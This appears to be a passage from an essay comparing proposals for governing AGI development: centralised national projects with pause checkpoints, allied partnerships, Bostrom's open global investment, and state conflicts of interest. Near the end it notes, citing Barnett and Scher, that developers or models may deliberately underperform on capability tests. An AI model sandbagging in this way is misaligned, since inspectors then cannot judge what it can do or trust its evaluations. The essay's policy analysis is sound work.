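Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous. She thinks one important advantage of a single project is that it could set one list of safety thresholds and keep to it without worrying about domestic rivals. Companies promise to pause if their models become too dangerous, but competition gives them a reason to weaken those promises. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival got ahead.

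She would let any technical employee stop a training run immediately, but keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior staff. The project would have to pass checkpoints before training, after the main part of training, before internal use, and before giving a model new permissions. At each checkpoint, technical staff would have to show that the model was safe enough to continue, and a civilian board of experts could approve it only by a supermajority. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. A separate division would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises, and internal auditors would check how the project handled risk.

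These rules are more demanding than anything the companies accept now, and Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably be necessary, because nobody can yet prove that a much more advanced model is safe. But she admits that fear of a foreign rival could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission had civilian leaders and expert advisers too, and Truman overruled most of them on the hydrogen bomb. A president who had founded an AGI project to beat China would face similar pressure, and could ask Congress to change the board's powers.

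### Sharing a project with allies or investors

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He ranks the allied partnership first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. He ranks private projects first only on feasibility. Allies would share the cost and bring the chip factories, skilled people and cheap energy that the United States needs. They would also make a secret attack harder to plan, which might reassure Beijing.

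I am less sure about legitimacy. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, while allies are "notified or consulted" and can leave if they are unhappy. An ally that had sent its best researchers and billions of dollars to an American site would find it hard to leave. His model is the F-35 fighter, a joint programme that gives the United States first access and the greatest benefit, and that is notorious for cost overruns.

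Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together, but the group said it did not plan to continue most of that work.

Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, proposes a different approach called open global investment, in which private companies would build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals such as China. In one version, anyone could buy ordinary shares, while shares with 10 or 1,000 times as many votes would go to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would regulate the company and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it. In the race model's terms, shared ownership lowers enmity, because a rival that holds shares gains something when the company wins.

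Bostrom thinks an AI company with shares open to investors worldwide would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity from ownership. On the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. Inside the United States, however, the richest 1 per cent hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares by his own figures, so most Americans would probably own more of an equal national project than of a company whose shares they cannot afford. Shareholders would also get dividends and votes but no right to use the model, so the company would not be public AI in the Public AI Network's sense.

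The promise not to nationalise is the weakest part of Bostrom's proposal. He wants laws, treaties and data centres in several countries to back it up. But in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and Trump said he might take stakes in the leading laboratories. A Chinese fund would have good reason to doubt its shares were safe. Bostrom accepts that current foreign participation is not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, and claims only that wider ownership might make those projects a little less urgent.

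### When the state both builds and regulates

A government that both builds AI models and regulates other developers' models has the same kind of conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission had over reactors. This conflict could arise under Belfield's plan, because the same governments would run the project and decide who may buy the best chips, and the project would benefit when they refused a buyer. He proposes that an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspect the project.

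Owning shares creates a milder version of the conflict. If the government held the $70 billion stake in OpenAI that Altman's suggestion implied, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $7 billion. Bostrom's model separates the roles of regulator and owner more clearly, because the host government regulates the company and need not own any of it. But he thinks regulation may be too slow for AGI, and officials might have to meet the company regularly or even work inside it. Regulators who work that closely with it may start to share its view of the risks.

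The usual reply is that a state with no capacity of its own cannot regulate, because it has to believe what the companies tell it. This is a good argument for hiring experts and buying computers, but a weaker one for building a frontier model. Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the US officials who apparently made Anthropic withdraw two models in 2026 had a frontier model of their own. Training smaller models would help inspectors understand the ones they inspect, and a public research computer is enough for that.

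Building a frontier model would not solve the hardest problem of inspection, which is establishing the upper limit of what a model can do. Barnett and Scher point out that nobody knows how to do this, and that developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately do badly on tests. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the staff of a government project to face the same difficulty with their own models.

If a government builds a frontier model anyway, it should hold the model to the same thresholds as private ones and keep its inspectors separate from its builders. In the example with a minimum safety level of 0.8, an exempt state laboratory would be the only team allowed to go below that level.
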